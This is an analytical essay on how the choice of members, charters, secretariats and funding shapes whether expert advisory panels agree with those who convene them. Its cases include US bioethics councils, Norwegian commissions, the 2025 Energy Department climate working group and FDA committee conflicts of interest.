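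Childress, a member of the panel, describes its selection in *Deliberations of the Human Fetal Tissue Transplantation Research Panel*. NIH took nominations from Congress, the executive branch and interested organisations, and chose 21 people. The chair, Arlin Adams, was a retired judge and a Republican who opposed abortion, and three other members strongly opposed it. Just before the first meeting, the White House leaked a draft order that would have banned the research.

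The panel nevertheless voted 18 to 3 that funding the research was "acceptable public policy" if NIH adopted safeguards, and NIH's standing advisory committee endorsed the report unanimously. In November 1989 Louis Sullivan, the health secretary under George H. W. Bush, extended the suspension indefinitely (Fletcher 1992, *Abortion Politics, Science, and Research Ethics*). Sullivan argued that the research would lead to more abortions, which the panel had thought highly unlikely.

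The government was divided, and the panel agreed with the agency that chose its members, although it looks as if it defied its convener. The department wrote the questions and had doubts about the research, while NIH chose the members and wanted the research. Opponents of the research had said when they saw the roster that it leaned in favour. The best evidence against that claim is Adams, who opposed abortion in all but very limited circumstances, yet supported federal funding because he expected private researchers to do the work anyway, without supervision.

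In 1994, under Clinton, NIH convened another panel to propose rules for funding research on human embryos. Its chair, Steven Muller, was frank about one of its purposes. *'Spare' Embryos & 'Symbolic' Life* (Andrusko, 1994), an editorial for an anti-abortion newspaper, quotes him as saying that a panel could never persuade the whole public but could win tolerance with "what looks like a defensible, open process". The panel recommended government funding for embryo research and, under strict rules, for creating embryos for some studies.

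On 2 December 1994, the day NIH's advisory committee formally received the proposal, Clinton told NIH not to pay for creating embryos for research (*Statement on Federal Funding of Research on Human Embryos*, 1994). Many scientists thought he was trying to appease the conservative majority that voters had just elected to Congress, according to Hoke's *President's Action On Embryos Drawing Fire From Scientists*.

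### Clinton's own commission

In the same statement, Clinton announced plans for a National Bioethics Advisory Commission. He appointed its members, so this time the president whose policy was at stake had also chosen the advisers.

After scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep, in February 1997, Clinton gave the commission 90 days to recommend ways to prevent abuse of the technique. The commission concluded that trying to create a child by cloning was morally unacceptable at that time. Clinton accepted many of its six recommendations, including one to keep a moratorium on federal funding for such attempts. Meslin, who worked for the commission, contrasts this with what happened over its next controversial topic in *The Once and Future Role of Policy Advice for Health Regulation*.

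In November 1998 scientists reported growing human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into nearly any type of cell. Extracting them destroyed the embryo, and since 1995 Congress had banned federal funding for research that did so. Clinton asked the commission for advice. It proposed that the government pay for research using embryos left over from fertility treatment, including extracting the cells, which would have required a change in the law. According to *Ethical Issues in Human Stem Cell Research*, the White House rejected the proposal on 14 July 1999, two months before the commission published its report.

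The National Bioethics Advisory Commission's 1999 report on stem cell research is the clearest case of a US bioethics commission contradicting the president who appointed it. But the commission also advised against funding research on embryos created for that purpose, which matched what Clinton had said in 1994. It disagreed with the White House only about funding research on leftover embryos, which an act of Congress prohibited.

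### How Bush and Kass chose the President's Council

In a speech on 9 August 2001, George W. Bush announced that the government would fund research on embryonic stem cells only if scientists had already grown them by then. The commission's chair had written to him the month before to offer its help, but Bush used the speech to propose a new council instead. He therefore decided the most contested question before appointing anyone to advise on it.

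Bush picked Leon Kass of the University of Chicago as chair. Kass had argued against human cloning in a 1997 essay, *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, and had already advised Bush on stem cells that July. Bush had asked him to bring someone with a different view, and Kass brought Daniel Callahan, an ethicist and old friend, who turned out to agree with Kass. Callahan said they had never discussed the subject, but Slate quoted another ethicist who thought anyone in the field would have guessed Callahan's position. Even if the mistake was innocent, it was a bad sign, because Kass would soon be choosing a whole council.

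Kass nominated the other 17 members and Bush approved all of them, according to *The US President's Council on Bioethics (2001-2009)*. One of them was Elizabeth Blackburn, a cell biologist at the University of California, San Francisco. She later told the New York Times that, after Kass invited her, the White House personnel office vetted her and asked, among other things, "Who did you vote for?" The interview is quoted in Reason's *Bioethics Blast from the Past*. The question suggests that the White House cared about its advisers' politics.

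In CBHD's *To Clone or Not to Clone*, the Council's executive director denied that opponents of cloning or abortion dominated the Council. Other defenders pointed out that at least half the members had publicly supported making stem cell lines from embryos. But Blackburn and another member, the cancer researcher Janet Rowley, expected to be outnumbered. In *Reason as Our Guide* (2004), they write that they joined only after Kass and Bush assured them that the Council would hear their views and include them in its statements. A convener who wanted only agreement would probably not have invited either of them.

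Bush's executive order also allowed the Council to advise him without reaching a consensus. Capron notes that the Council was the only one of the seven bodies without a strong drive towards consensus, because Kass believed that members would understand an issue better by setting out their competing moral positions.

### The cloning report

Kass made human cloning the Council's first topic. Reproductive cloning would create a child who is a genetic copy of someone else. In research cloning, scientists make a cloned embryo and take stem cells from it, destroying it within about two weeks. Bush's view of both was already public. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that he strongly opposed human cloning and was unwilling to let federal money pay for cloning embryos for any purpose.

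In July 2002 the President's Council on Bioethics unanimously opposed reproductive cloning. This is weak evidence of its independence, because Clinton's commission had also rejected the practice and hardly anyone in Congress defended it. Research cloning was a better test, and *Human Cloning and Human Dignity* (2002) gives the Council members' individual views on it. Seven favored permitting it under regulation, three favored a moratorium, seven favored a ban, and one took no position.

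On policy, a majority of ten members recommended a four-year national moratorium on publicly and privately funded research cloning while the government reviewed the whole field. The other seven recommended letting the research go ahead with regulation. In *Bioethics Council Releases Mixed Cloning Report* (2002), the American Society for Cell Biology, which Blackburn had once led, blamed the outcome on "last minute maneuvering by anti-research members". But seven members supported a ban and seven supported the research, so neither side could get a majority without some of the other three. Supporters of a ban could accept a moratorium as a step towards one, so the vote could have gone this way without any manoeuvring.

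Bush had wanted a ban on all human cloning, and the House of Representatives had already passed one. The White House still urged the Senate to do the same that year, as Christianity Today's *Cloning* (2002) reported. The American Life League, an anti-abortion group, complained that Bush had broken his commitments. PBS NewsHour covered the result under the headline *President's Council Rejects Complete Cloning Ban* (2002).

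However, the moratorium would have moved the law a long way toward Bush's position. Privately funded scientists could legally clone embryos for research in most states, and ten members wanted to stop them for four years. In January 2002 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, had also opposed reproductive cloning but supported continuing research cloning. The two bodies read much of the same science and differed mainly over the moral status of the embryo.

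In January 2002, an outsider who knew the roster could have predicted that the Council would not endorse research cloning, but would have found it much harder to predict that the members would decline to recommend a permanent ban. So the Council was able to give Bush less than he asked for, though it was unlikely to tell him he was wrong.

### The replacements of February 2004

On 27 February 2004 the White House ended the Council terms of Blackburn and William May, an ethicist who had also supported research cloning. Blackburn learned of it when she returned a call from the personnel office. May, who was 76, said he had never really planned to serve more than two years, so his departure is weaker evidence of a purge than hers. A third seat had been empty since Stephen Carter resigned in 2002.

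Bush filled the seats with Benjamin Carson, a children's neurosurgeon, and two political scientists, Diana Schaub and Peter Lawler. The Advocate (2004) reported that Blackburn accused Bush of "stacking the council with the compliant". A White House spokeswoman answered that the aim was to bring in people with other expertise and experience.

Kass called the accusations "malicious and false" in the Washington Post's *We Don't Play Politics with Science* (2004). He said the Council was moving from reproduction and genetics to neuroscience and behaviour, so it needed different expertise from Blackburn's. He also mentioned that she had missed many meetings (about half, according to Slate). He could also point out that Rowley, who had shared many of Blackburn's objections, was still on the Council.

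The move to neuroscience is a reasonable explanation for choosing Carson, but not for adding two more political scientists. Kass said he did not know the new members' views on cloning. Yet Schaub had said on a panel with him in October 2002 that an open-minded reader of the cloning report would want to ban all cloning, and she had called cloning evil in print in 2003. Carson had signed a petition against all human cloning. Lawler told a newspaper that he did not oppose research cloning, although he wanted the law to reflect the view that abortion was wrong.

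The change in membership may have given Bush the majority for a ban on research cloning that he had lacked in 2002. Suppose that Blackburn and May were both among the seven members who would permit research cloning, and that no remaining member changed their mind. Without them, five members favour permitting it, three a moratorium and seven a ban. Schaub and Carson raise the number for a ban to nine of eighteen, and Lawler would be the tenth if his opposition to abortion led him to join them.

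The estimate doesn't depend on why Blackburn left. Slate used the right test for a forecast, which is whether Kass's choice of successors would look balanced if lightning had killed her. Slate thought it would not.

Blackburn also objected to how the Council wrote its reports, and she and Rowley gave examples from *Beyond Therapy* (2003), on using biotechnology to enhance people, and *Monitoring Stem Cell Research* (2004). The first report stressed a link between longer life and lower fertility, although they had supplied research showing no necessary mechanism connecting the two. It quoted a scientist who said the real goal of ageing research was to keep people alive forever, and the Council declined their request to add more typical views. They also thought the stem cell report glossed over how much less scientists knew about most adult stem cells than about embryonic ones.

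Kass replied in Zorich's *A Bush Bioethics Brawl* that every member had the right to add a dissenting statement, and that Blackburn had signed both reports without adding one. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *President's Council on Bioethics* (2004) cites an article in which Blackburn says that she submitted a dissenting opinion and the Council left it out. Both accounts could be partly true if she sent objections to the text but never filed a formal personal statement.

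Cook (2004), in *Ethics as Our Guide*, accepted that her corrections were probably well founded, but argued that better science would not settle whether destroying embryos is wrong. That is a fair point about the moral question, but it does not excuse one-sided science in a report that a president's advisers present as neutral. Neither report recommended any policy, though, so the errors did not change a recommendation.

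The Council leaned towards Bush at its founding, but it was not strictly confirmatory, since seven of its members supported research cloning and it declined to back his ban. The 2004 replacements brought it much closer to being confirmatory on questions about embryos. We can't test this against a later verdict, because the Council did not publish another report on cloning, and after 2002 Kass had steered it away from policy recommendations.

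Obama dismissed all 18 members of the President's Council on Bioethics in June 2009, about two weeks before their planned last meeting. Pellegrino, the Council's last chair, and his colleague Davis write in *President's Council on Bioethics* (2009) that some observers saw this as revenge, since several members had signed a statement against Obama's stem cell policy, but that the president was entitled to dismiss them and owed no explanation. A White House spokesman called the Council a "philosophically leaning advisory group" and said that its successor would offer "practical policy options".

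### How often did panels disagree with presidents?

Five verdicts in the series dealt with embryos or fetal tissue and came up against a president's own policy.

| Panel | Who chose the members | President's side | Panel's advice | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal tissue panel, 1988 | NIH | Against funding transplants | Fund them, with safeguards | No |
| Embryo panel, 1994 | NIH | Against paying to create embryos | Pay for it in some cases | No |
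| Clinton's commission, 1997 | Clinton | Against cloning children | Unacceptable for now | Yes |
| Clinton's commission, 1999 | Clinton | Against paying to extract stem cells | Pay for it, using leftover embryos | No |
| Bush's Council, 2002 | Kass and Bush | For banning all cloning | Ban reproductive cloning, pause research cloning | Partly |

Panel B, the invented confirmatory panel from the first section, agrees with its convener 94.5% of the time when half the convener's positions are sound. If all five bioethics panels had been like Panel B, and we count 2002 as agreement, the chance of three or more disagreeing with their presidents would be less than 1 in 600. On this count, the panels were not all rubber stamps.

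The result changes if we ask whether the panels agreed with whoever chose their members. NIH wanted to fund the fetal tissue research and, as a research agency, had an interest in a permissive answer about embryos. If we count both its panels as agreeing with it, the only refusal left is the one in 1999, and five confirmatory panels would produce at least one refusal about 25% of the time. If we also count 2002 as a refusal, the chance of at least two is about 3%. These figures assume the verdicts were independent, which they weren't, because the same dispute about abortion affected nearly all of them. Five cases are also too few to settle how common confirmatory panels were.

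In all three clear refusals, the panel was also more willing than the president to fund research. Doctors, scientists and academic ethicists may lean that way whoever appoints them, in which case their disagreement with a president does not prove they were open to persuasion. Kass deliberately avoided filling the Council with professional bioethicists, and Blackburn counted only three full-time biomedical scientists on it. Its unusual membership may partly explain why its majority was warier of research cloning than the National Academies had been six months earlier.

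The panels' formal features don't distinguish those that agreed with their conveners from those that didn't. Clinton's commission both agreed and disagreed with him under largely the same arrangements, and an opponent of abortion chaired the panel that approved fetal tissue research. Members' earlier statements on the disputed question are a better guide, and the fetal tissue debate offers a second panel to check this against.

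In 2020 Donald Trump's administration set up a board to review the ethics of individual research proposals that used fetal tissue. BioEdge reported a count by the journal Science that found ten of the 15 members, including the chair, were known to oppose abortion. Winter noted in *Most Members of Federal Fetal Tissue Ethics Panel Oppose Abortion* that by August the board had rejected 13 of the 14 proposals it had considered. The 1988 panel, with its three strong opponents and a chair who shared their view of abortion, had approved the same kind of research in principle by 18 to 3. The two votes are not strictly comparable, because the 2020 board had a narrower task and could consider whether scientists now had alternatives to fetal tissue. Still, the two rosters gave good reason, before either panel met, to expect different answers.

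## What do the charter, the staff and the budget reveal?

The two fetal tissue panels had different tasks as well as different members. A convener sets the task in the charter, often before naming any members, so the charter may be the first evidence an outsider gets about a panel. The staff and the budget show who will gather the evidence and write the report, and whether the members could afford to check any of it.

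### Reading a charter line by line

A charter may take the conclusion for granted or leave out options the convener dislikes. Its deadline may fall so close to a scheduled decision that a critical report would come too late to change anything. The members may also have no power to widen the task if they find that the real problem lies outside it.

Suppose a health minister plans to merge a region's four maternity units into two, and appoints a panel with the following invented charter.

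| Line of the charter | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| "Advise the minister on how to merge the four maternity units into two, so that care becomes safer." | The members can choose how to merge, but have nowhere to say whether to. The minister also treats it as a fact that merging is safer, which is the claim most worth checking. |
| "Consider staffing, transport and timing." | Deaths and injuries are missing from the list. Without a word like "including", members who study them are exceeding their task. |
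| "Treat the budget agreed in May as fixed." | If that budget pays for only two units, the minister has ruled out keeping three or four without mentioning either. |
| "Report by 1 September." | The minister is due to sign building contracts on 15 September. Two weeks is enough to adjust the plan but not to replace it. |
| "The minister may amend these terms." | Members who want a wider task must ask the person whose plan they would be questioning. |

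The charter does not mention the contracts, so an outsider would have to find their date in the ministry's other announcements. It is therefore worth looking up what the convener has scheduled for the weeks after a panel reports.

An open version of the first line might read: "Compare keeping four units, three units or two. For each, estimate deaths and serious injuries among mothers and babies, journey times and cost, and recommend one." The minister's plan is still one of the options, and the panel will recommend it if it is the best of the three. The minister could add that members may consider other options, and should tell them if the May budget rules out the safest one.

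A quick test of any charter is to imagine the report its convener would least like to receive and check whether the members could write it without departing from the charter. Under the minister's version they could not, because recommending that all four units be kept would mean refusing to do the job.

A narrow charter is not dishonest if the convener admits to having already decided. But the panel's report is then no evidence about whether merging the units is safer, because its members would have described a way to merge them either way. The minister misleads people only by later telling parliament that an expert panel backed the merger.

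Loaded questions don't always produce the answer the convener wants. The fetal tissue panel of 1988 supported the research even though most of its questions were about abortion. The members had room to disagree because the department had at least asked whether the research was acceptable. An open question can be less open than it looks if everyone involved knows which answer the minister wants, as in an example from a study of Norwegian commissions.

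### Ministers, civil servants and the pen

Hesstvedt and Christensen (2021), in *Political and administrative control of expert groups*, asked how Norwegian governments steer the commissions they appoint. They interviewed 15 civil servants and 11 academics, most of whom had worked on at least two commissions. They then looked for the same patterns in data on 413 commissions that had reported since 1990 and had at least one academic member.

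None of the civil servants could recall a minister or other politician interfering with a commission once it had started work. Politicians steered commissions beforehand, through the mandate, or charter, and the choice of members. One health ministry official described a commission whose formal task was to assess whether a programme should continue, but said it was "pretty explicit that we were supposed to propose cuts".

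Civil servants also influence the commission at this stage, since they write the first draft of the mandate and usually propose the first list of names. Unlike ministers, they continue to influence it after it starts. The ministry chooses the secretaries, who usually do much of the writing. One academic member said the secretariat had edited a chapter between meetings, deleting points the members had agreed on and adding new ones, and wondered, "Who had really decided this?" Another academic, who chaired a commission for the finance ministry, told the secretaries to follow the chair's instructions rather than the ministry's, and said they were furious.

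Some ministries also put a senior official on the commission itself. One informant thought the official was there "to keep watch". Another said that if a secretariat working for the finance ministry thinks the commission is going wrong, it tells the ministry's representative, who can speak and make proposals as a member. Hesstvedt and Christensen suggest that officials avoid criticism for this because nobody can easily tell when they are offering expertise and when they are defending the ministry's line. A minister who tried to steer the commission this way would appear to be pressuring the experts, and an academic with a secure job elsewhere might say so in public.

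The conditions for this kind of influence are common in the data. Ministry officials made up 63% of secretaries but only 4% of chairs, while academics made up 6% of secretaries and 48% of chairs. Someone who judged these commissions by their chairs would therefore see a good deal of academic independence, even though ministry staff did most of the drafting. The average commission had 3.5 secretaries, of whom 1.7 worked for the ministry that had appointed it. The remaining ministry officials came from other ministries, which may have had different views.

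The choice of interviewees probably led to some understatement of the conflict, because Hesstvedt and Christensen looked for people who had served more than once, and an academic who fought with a ministry is less likely to be invited back. Memory may have the opposite effect, since people remember a row with a secretary better than a year of smooth cooperation. A handful of stories also can't show how often secretariats delete agreed text.

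### Experts whom only one side appoints

Interviewees also said that left-wing governments tended to reappoint academics who had served under earlier left-wing governments, and that centre-right governments did the same with theirs. To measure this, Hesstvedt and Christensen counted the academics who had served on more than one commission and had always been appointed by the same political bloc. The average commission had 2.55 academics, of whom 0.57, or more than a fifth, were in this group.

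Some of these academics will have served only one bloc by chance. If each appointment were equally likely to come from either bloc, this would be true of half of the academics who served exactly twice and a quarter of those who served three times. The measure also misses academics whom a government chose for their politics but appointed only once. The figure of a fifth is therefore a poor estimate of how many academics governments chose for political reasons, and is more useful for comparing ministries.

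Commissions under the finance ministry had significantly more one-bloc academics than other commissions. They also had more secretaries from the ministry's own staff and more senior officials as members. Commissions under the culture ministry had fewer one-bloc academics. This fits the idea that conveners exert more control where the stakes are higher. But the finance ministry also has more expert staff to lend, and a ministry that reuses the same academics more often would have more one-bloc academics too.

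A forecaster can make the same check for a single panel by listing each member's earlier appointments and who made them. One member with a one-sided record means little, but if nearly all the members with a record have served only under the convener's party, chance is a much less likely explanation.

Hesstvedt and Christensen measured attempts at control, but they say they did not test whether those attempts changed what commissions recommended. A ministry secretariat therefore gives the ministry an opportunity to influence a report, but it doesn't prove that the report will follow the ministry's line.

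### Why ministry staff may be the best people for the job

Most of the academics in the Norwegian study, including some who complained about interference, said the ministry's secretaries were valuable because they knew the subject. Officials know which data exist, how the current law works in practice, and which proposals have already failed. A commission without them could easily recommend something that nobody can carry out. An outside secretariat would have to learn all this from the ministry, and its staff may have interests of their own, such as winning the next contract.

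Permanent officials also don't always share the convener's view. Career staff at EPA and CDC, for example, disagreed with their political leaders about fine particles and lead. If the staff had drafted the committees' reports, the reports would have been further from what those leaders wanted.

It helps to know whose position the panel might confirm and whether the people drafting its report share that position. A secretariat from the finance ministry makes a commission more likely to endorse a tax rule that the ministry has defended for years. If a new minister wants to scrap the rule over the ministry's objections, the same secretariat makes the commission less likely to simply agree with the minister.

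A convener can also keep the officials' knowledge while reducing their influence over the text, by giving the chair the right to direct the secretaries while they work for the commission and by recruiting some of them from elsewhere. Members can insist on seeing who made each change to a draft, which would have answered the Norwegian academic's question.

### What hours and money buy

Commissions in Hesstvedt and Christensen's data average about ten members and 3.5 secretaries. Suppose, with invented hours, that such a commission meets on ten days and each member spends another day preparing for each meeting. The members then work 200 days in total. If the secretaries work half-time for a year, or about 110 days each, they work 385 days in total. More importantly, each secretary spends more than five times as long on the material as each member. Members can change a draft they disagree with,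 but they will seldom have time to write another.

The budget matters for a similar reason. Suppose the health ministry's model predicts that merging the maternity units will save twelve lives a year. If the panel has funds, it can hire a statistician to rerun the model with longer ambulance journeys. Otherwise it can only ask the ministry to do so or say that it has doubts. Ministers can easily dismiss doubts that have no numbers behind them, so a poorly funded panel tends to choose among options the convener has already analysed, using the convener's figures.

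American charters include a cost estimate and must also give the estimated number and frequency of the committee's meetings (Environmental Defense Fund and Union of Concerned Scientists, *Complaint for Declaratory, Injunctive, and Mandamus Relief*, 2025). Anyone can download the charters from a public database and compare these numbers with the committee's task. Two meetings a year may be plenty for commenting on an agency's plans, but they are not enough to review a whole field of research independently of the agency.

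Who controls the budget is a better sign of a panel's independence than how large the budget is. A large budget does little for independence if the convener decides which studies to commission, and a small one may mean only that the convener has lost interest in the subject. Members who already know the evidence well can also manage on very little, as the particulate panel that EPA had dismissed did in 2019, although it was working from the agency's own drafts. It is most reassuring when members can hire their own analysts, choose their lead secretary, and spend money without asking the convener first.

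### The Climate Working Group

In 2025 the US Department of Energy convened a panel with no charter, no public meetings and very little time. A lawsuit later forced the department to release more than 68,000 pages of the panel's records, so we know unusually well what its convener asked for.

In 2009 EPA determined that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and this endangerment finding is the legal basis for the agency's limits on emissions from vehicles. On the first day of his second term, in January 2025, Donald Trump ordered a review of whether the finding should stand. In March Lee Zeldin, the head of EPA, announced that the agency would reconsider it, and spoke of driving a dagger into "the heart of the climate change religion". By then there was little doubt that the government wanted the finding withdrawn.

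That same month Chris Wright, the energy secretary, planned a group to write a report on climate science. According to the complaint in a later lawsuit by two advocacy groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, Wright asked Travis Fisher of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, to assemble the group, and also telephoned its five members himself. They were John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. All five had publicly argued that mainstream assessments overstate the harm from climate change. Four of them were on a list of climate sceptics that the Heartland Institute, another think tank, had sent EPA in 2017 for an earlier exercise.

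The complaint gives only one side's account, but the government did not dispute that Wright had personally invited the members. Fisher wrote that the report was meant to "cut against the prevailing narrative that climate change is an existential threat". In a foreword to the report, Wright said he had commissioned it to provide clarity and balance.

The members' emails show that their task was closely tied to EPA's decision. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Newly Disclosed Records Show Trump Administration’s Unlawful Actions* (2026) quotes many of them. The plaintiffs picked the quotations, so they probably show the group at its worst, but the messages about the task and the timetable came from the Energy Department's own political appointees and are hard to read any other way. On 14 April one of these officials sent the members the sections of the Clean Air Act under which EPA had made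 the endangerment finding, to help with "targeting your work". On 19 April an official told them that their "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to that finding, and that EPA wanted the document to carry the Energy Department's branding.

The members' first deadline seems to have been 30 April, less than three weeks after they first met on 11 April. Later in April an official who was expecting a new deadline from EPA wrote that the agency would wait for the report and include it in its rulemaking. The group delivered the report on 27 May. One member had suggested a preface asking readers to make allowances because the group had only seven weeks. By contrast, EPA's original finding went through several rounds of public input, with two hearings and more than 380,000 comments.

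A secretariat matters most when panel members might disagree with the convener. The five members of this panel already agreed with Wright, so he had no need to edit their work. They had agreed to write the report on condition that no government official would edit it, and they said that the department had kept its word. Curry said that each author had approved the text line by line. These drafting arrangements alone would have made the panel look independent.

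The department did ask its own reviewers for comments in the last days before publication. They called parts of the draft "misleading" and "cherry picked", and said it covered very little of the literature since 2020. A political appointee told the group that most of the comments would probably be rejected and recommended minimal changes. EPA had asked for no major edits that would change the page numbers, presumably because its own proposal already cited them. The government's lawyers later quoted Curry as saying that several of the reviews were very useful and that the group had added references and made some fairly minor changes.

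On 29 July 2025 the department published the report, and the same day EPA proposed to rescind the endangerment finding, citing the report 22 times. According to Curry, the department had held the report back so that the two would come out together. More than 85 scientists soon published a rebuttal.

Wright wrote in the foreword that the report "faithfully reports the state of climate science today", and EPA used it as scientific support for a rule. Using the group as a deliberate opposition team would have been reasonable if the department had labelled the report as one side's case and invited a reply before anyone relied on it. People who accepted the mainstream view had largely written the earlier assessments, and its best-known critics might have found errors that others had missed.

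### The lawsuit

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued on 12 August, arguing that the group had broken FACA. By early September Wright had disbanded it, and the government argued there was nothing left to decide. Its only defence on the substance was that the group had merely met with officials to exchange facts or information, which FACA's regulations exempt.

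William Young, the federal judge hearing the case, rejected the defence on 17 September. The exemption is for loose gatherings where officials and outsiders trade views, Young (2025) explained, whereas Wright had assembled a fixed group to write a report. The group had also recommended an approach to climate policy, which made its report advice. Young refused to order the immediate release of the records, however, because the plaintiffs could still use them later to challenge EPA's final decision in court.

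In December the government stopped contesting the merits of the claims against the Energy Department. Clark (2025), in *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*, reports that its lawyer told the court there were "really no concessions" to present and that the September order had in effect resolved the matter. Judge Young ordered the department to hand over the records within two weeks.

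On 30 January 2026 Young ruled that the group had been a federal advisory committee and that the violations were "established as a matter of law", according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026). The department had not denied the allegations about closed meetings, missing records and lack of fair balance, according to a passage of the ruling quoted in Energy Central's *DOE’s climate warming FACA fiasco*. Young therefore did not have to weigh evidence on whether the members were balanced, so the case gives other judges little guidance on how to do so.

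The plaintiffs won less than they had asked for, and the report was still online on the day of the ruling. Environmental Defense Fund's *Plaintiffs’ Brief on Remedies with Respect to the Department of Energy* (2026) had urged Young to make the department take the report off its website. The brief argued that agencies could otherwise break the law freely as long as an illegal committee finished its work before anyone caught it. But Young was satisfied that releasing the records had repaired the harm to the plaintiffs, according to the summary in Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. He also dismissed EPA from the case because he found no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had violated the Act.

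EPA rescinded the endangerment finding two weeks later without using the report. Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report* quotes a footnote in the final rule that says EPA "is not relying" on the report because of concerns some commenters raised. EPA also told the outlet that it "did not engage at all" with the group. That is hard to reconcile with the emails about deadlines, unless EPA meant that everything went through the Energy Department. *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026) explains that the agency based the repeal on its reading of the Clean Air Act. The article describes a National Academies report as the most powerful of the critical comments. That report found that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009.

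The government reached the decision it wanted, and the panel ended up contributing nothing to the official reasons. This may be common for panels with obvious flaws, because a panel's support is useful to its convener only while critics and courts take it seriously. Dessler, a climate scientist who led the rebuttal, writes in *The Fix Is Still In* (2026) that a panel member told him the members have a revised report that responds to criticisms. He expects it to be no better.

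### What outsiders could have known about the group

The Energy Department did not announce the group until the day it published the report. Before then, an outsider had only scraps of information.

| | Public before 29 July 2025 | Came out later |
|---|---|---|
| Government's position | EPA meant to reconsider the finding | The Energy Department was preparing a report for EPA to cite |
| Members | From 8 July, that the department had taken on Christy and Koonin; their views were well known | Five sceptics were working as a group |
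| Task | Nothing | To update the science relevant to the endangerment finding |
| Deadline | Nothing | EPA's timetable set it |
| Meetings | Nothing | At least 18 in 2025, three of them after publication |
| Internal criticism | Nothing | The department's reviewers had objected to the draft |

The New York Times published the 8 July article after finding the two men in the department's internal staff list. Christy told the newspaper that he was unpaid and available to the department if needed. The group had finished its report six weeks earlier.

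Someone who read that article could have guessed that the department wanted scientific support for EPA's plan, and could have searched the public database for a committee charter and found none. A missing charter is a strong warning sign, but outsiders can't notice it if the convener keeps the whole panel secret.

If the department had followed the law, it would have made the group's existence and task public before the first meeting. It would also have had to explain why no existing committee could do the work, and how it planned to balance the membership and seek nominations widely. The members' names would then have been enough for a confident forecast, because all five had stated their views publicly for years. The emails about the task and the deadline would hardly have changed that forecast.

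Secrecy mainly kept the public from acting on such a forecast. Scientists could not ask for a sixth member who disagreed with the other five, or point out misread studies while the panel was still drafting. They also had to criticise the report without knowing that the Energy Department's own reviewers had made some of the same complaints. EPA's comment period closed on 22 September 2025, and the department did not have to produce the records until 22 December. The Environmental Defense Fund sent EPA a selection of them in January, three weeks before the agency issued its final rule.

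## Do panels paid for by industry side with the funder?

A company can pay individual experts who then sit on someone else's panel, or it can pay for the whole panel. Researchers know much more about the paid experts, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes transcripts of its drug committees' meetings, which record members' votes and declared financial ties. Whole panels are harder to compare, but four well-documented examples had very different arrangements for choosing members and publishing results.

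### Experts with ties to drug companies

The broadest evidence comes from *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review of 21 studies. The studies compared how often authors or committees with and without conflicts of interest favoured a drug or medical device. They covered clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces such as editorials, and literature reviews.

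Nejstgaard and colleagues measured the difference as a relative risk, which is the share of favourable documents among those with conflicts divided by the share among those without. For financial conflicts, the relative risk across all four types of document was 1.26 (95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.44), so conflicted authors made favourable recommendations 26% more often. But this combined analysis was not planned, and it includes opinion pieces, whose writers have more freedom than a committee and for which the relative risk was 2.62. For the 629 committee reports alone, the relative risk was 1.20, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.45, which just includes 1, or no difference.

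Nejstgaard and colleagues also warn about confounding, since 15 of the 21 studies compared documents that could differ in other ways, such as by covering different drugs. If cancer specialists had more company ties than other doctors, and cancer drugs more often deserved approval, committees with conflicted members would say yes more often even if the ties had no effect. The measured difference could also be too small, because 11 of the studies relied only on disclosed ties, and some of the "unconflicted" authors probably had ties they didn't disclose.

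### What a relative risk of 1.2 means for one panel

According to the review, there was one extra favourable report for every 7.7 from committees with conflicted members, compared with the same number from committees without. Together with the relative risk of 1.20, this implies that committees without conflicts favoured the product about 65% of the time and committees with conflicts about 78%.

A forecaster who learns that a drug committee includes someone with a company tie might raise the estimated chance of a favourable report from 65% to 78%. This is reasonable whether or not the ties caused the difference, as long as the committee resembles those in the studies. But even if the ties caused the whole difference, 65 of every 78 favourable reports would have been favourable without them, so nobody can conclude from a single favourable report that company money produced it.

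It is harder to say how much industry funding weakens a yes as evidence. Panel A, the invented independent panel from the first section, endorses 85% of sound positions and 25% of unsound ones, or 55% overall if half are sound. Raising that overall rate by a fifth gives 66%. If the extra endorsements were spread evenly over sound and unsound positions, a yes would raise a reader's belief that the position is sound from 50% to 73%, compared with 77% without them. If they all went to unsound positions, a yes would raise it to only 64%. The studies counted favourable recommendations without judging whether they were correct, so we can't tell from them which case is closer to the truth. Either way, a yes from this panel is still much more informative than one from Panel B, the confirmatory panel, which raises belief to 52%.

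### Votes on drug committees

Studies of individual votes can compare members who heard the same evidence on the same day. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings of FDA drug committees between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of them, at least one voter declared a conflict. Leaving out the voters with conflicts would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at eight and no different at four. It would not have changed which side had the majority at any meeting.

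Oddly, voters with ties to the manufacturer's competitors were more likely than unconflicted voters to support the drug, with a relative risk of 1.20. Voters with ties to the manufacturer were not, but only 11 meetings could be used to test this, so the result means little. Lurie and colleagues suggest that a tie to any company may indicate a favourable attitude to industry.

Pham-Kanter (2014), *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, covered far more data, with 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Members with a financial interest only in the sponsor, the company seeking approval, had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favor as members with no ties. Members who served on advisory boards for the sponsor alone had almost five times the odds of members with no ties. Members with interests in both the sponsor and its competitors showed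 no clear difference from members with none.

The same researcher, Genevieve Kanter, gave the results as percentages in a talk reported by AJMC, a managed care journal. A tie to the sponsor raised the chance of a favourable vote by about 10 percentage points. For people who advised the sponsor or had a stake in it, the chance rose from 50% to 85%.

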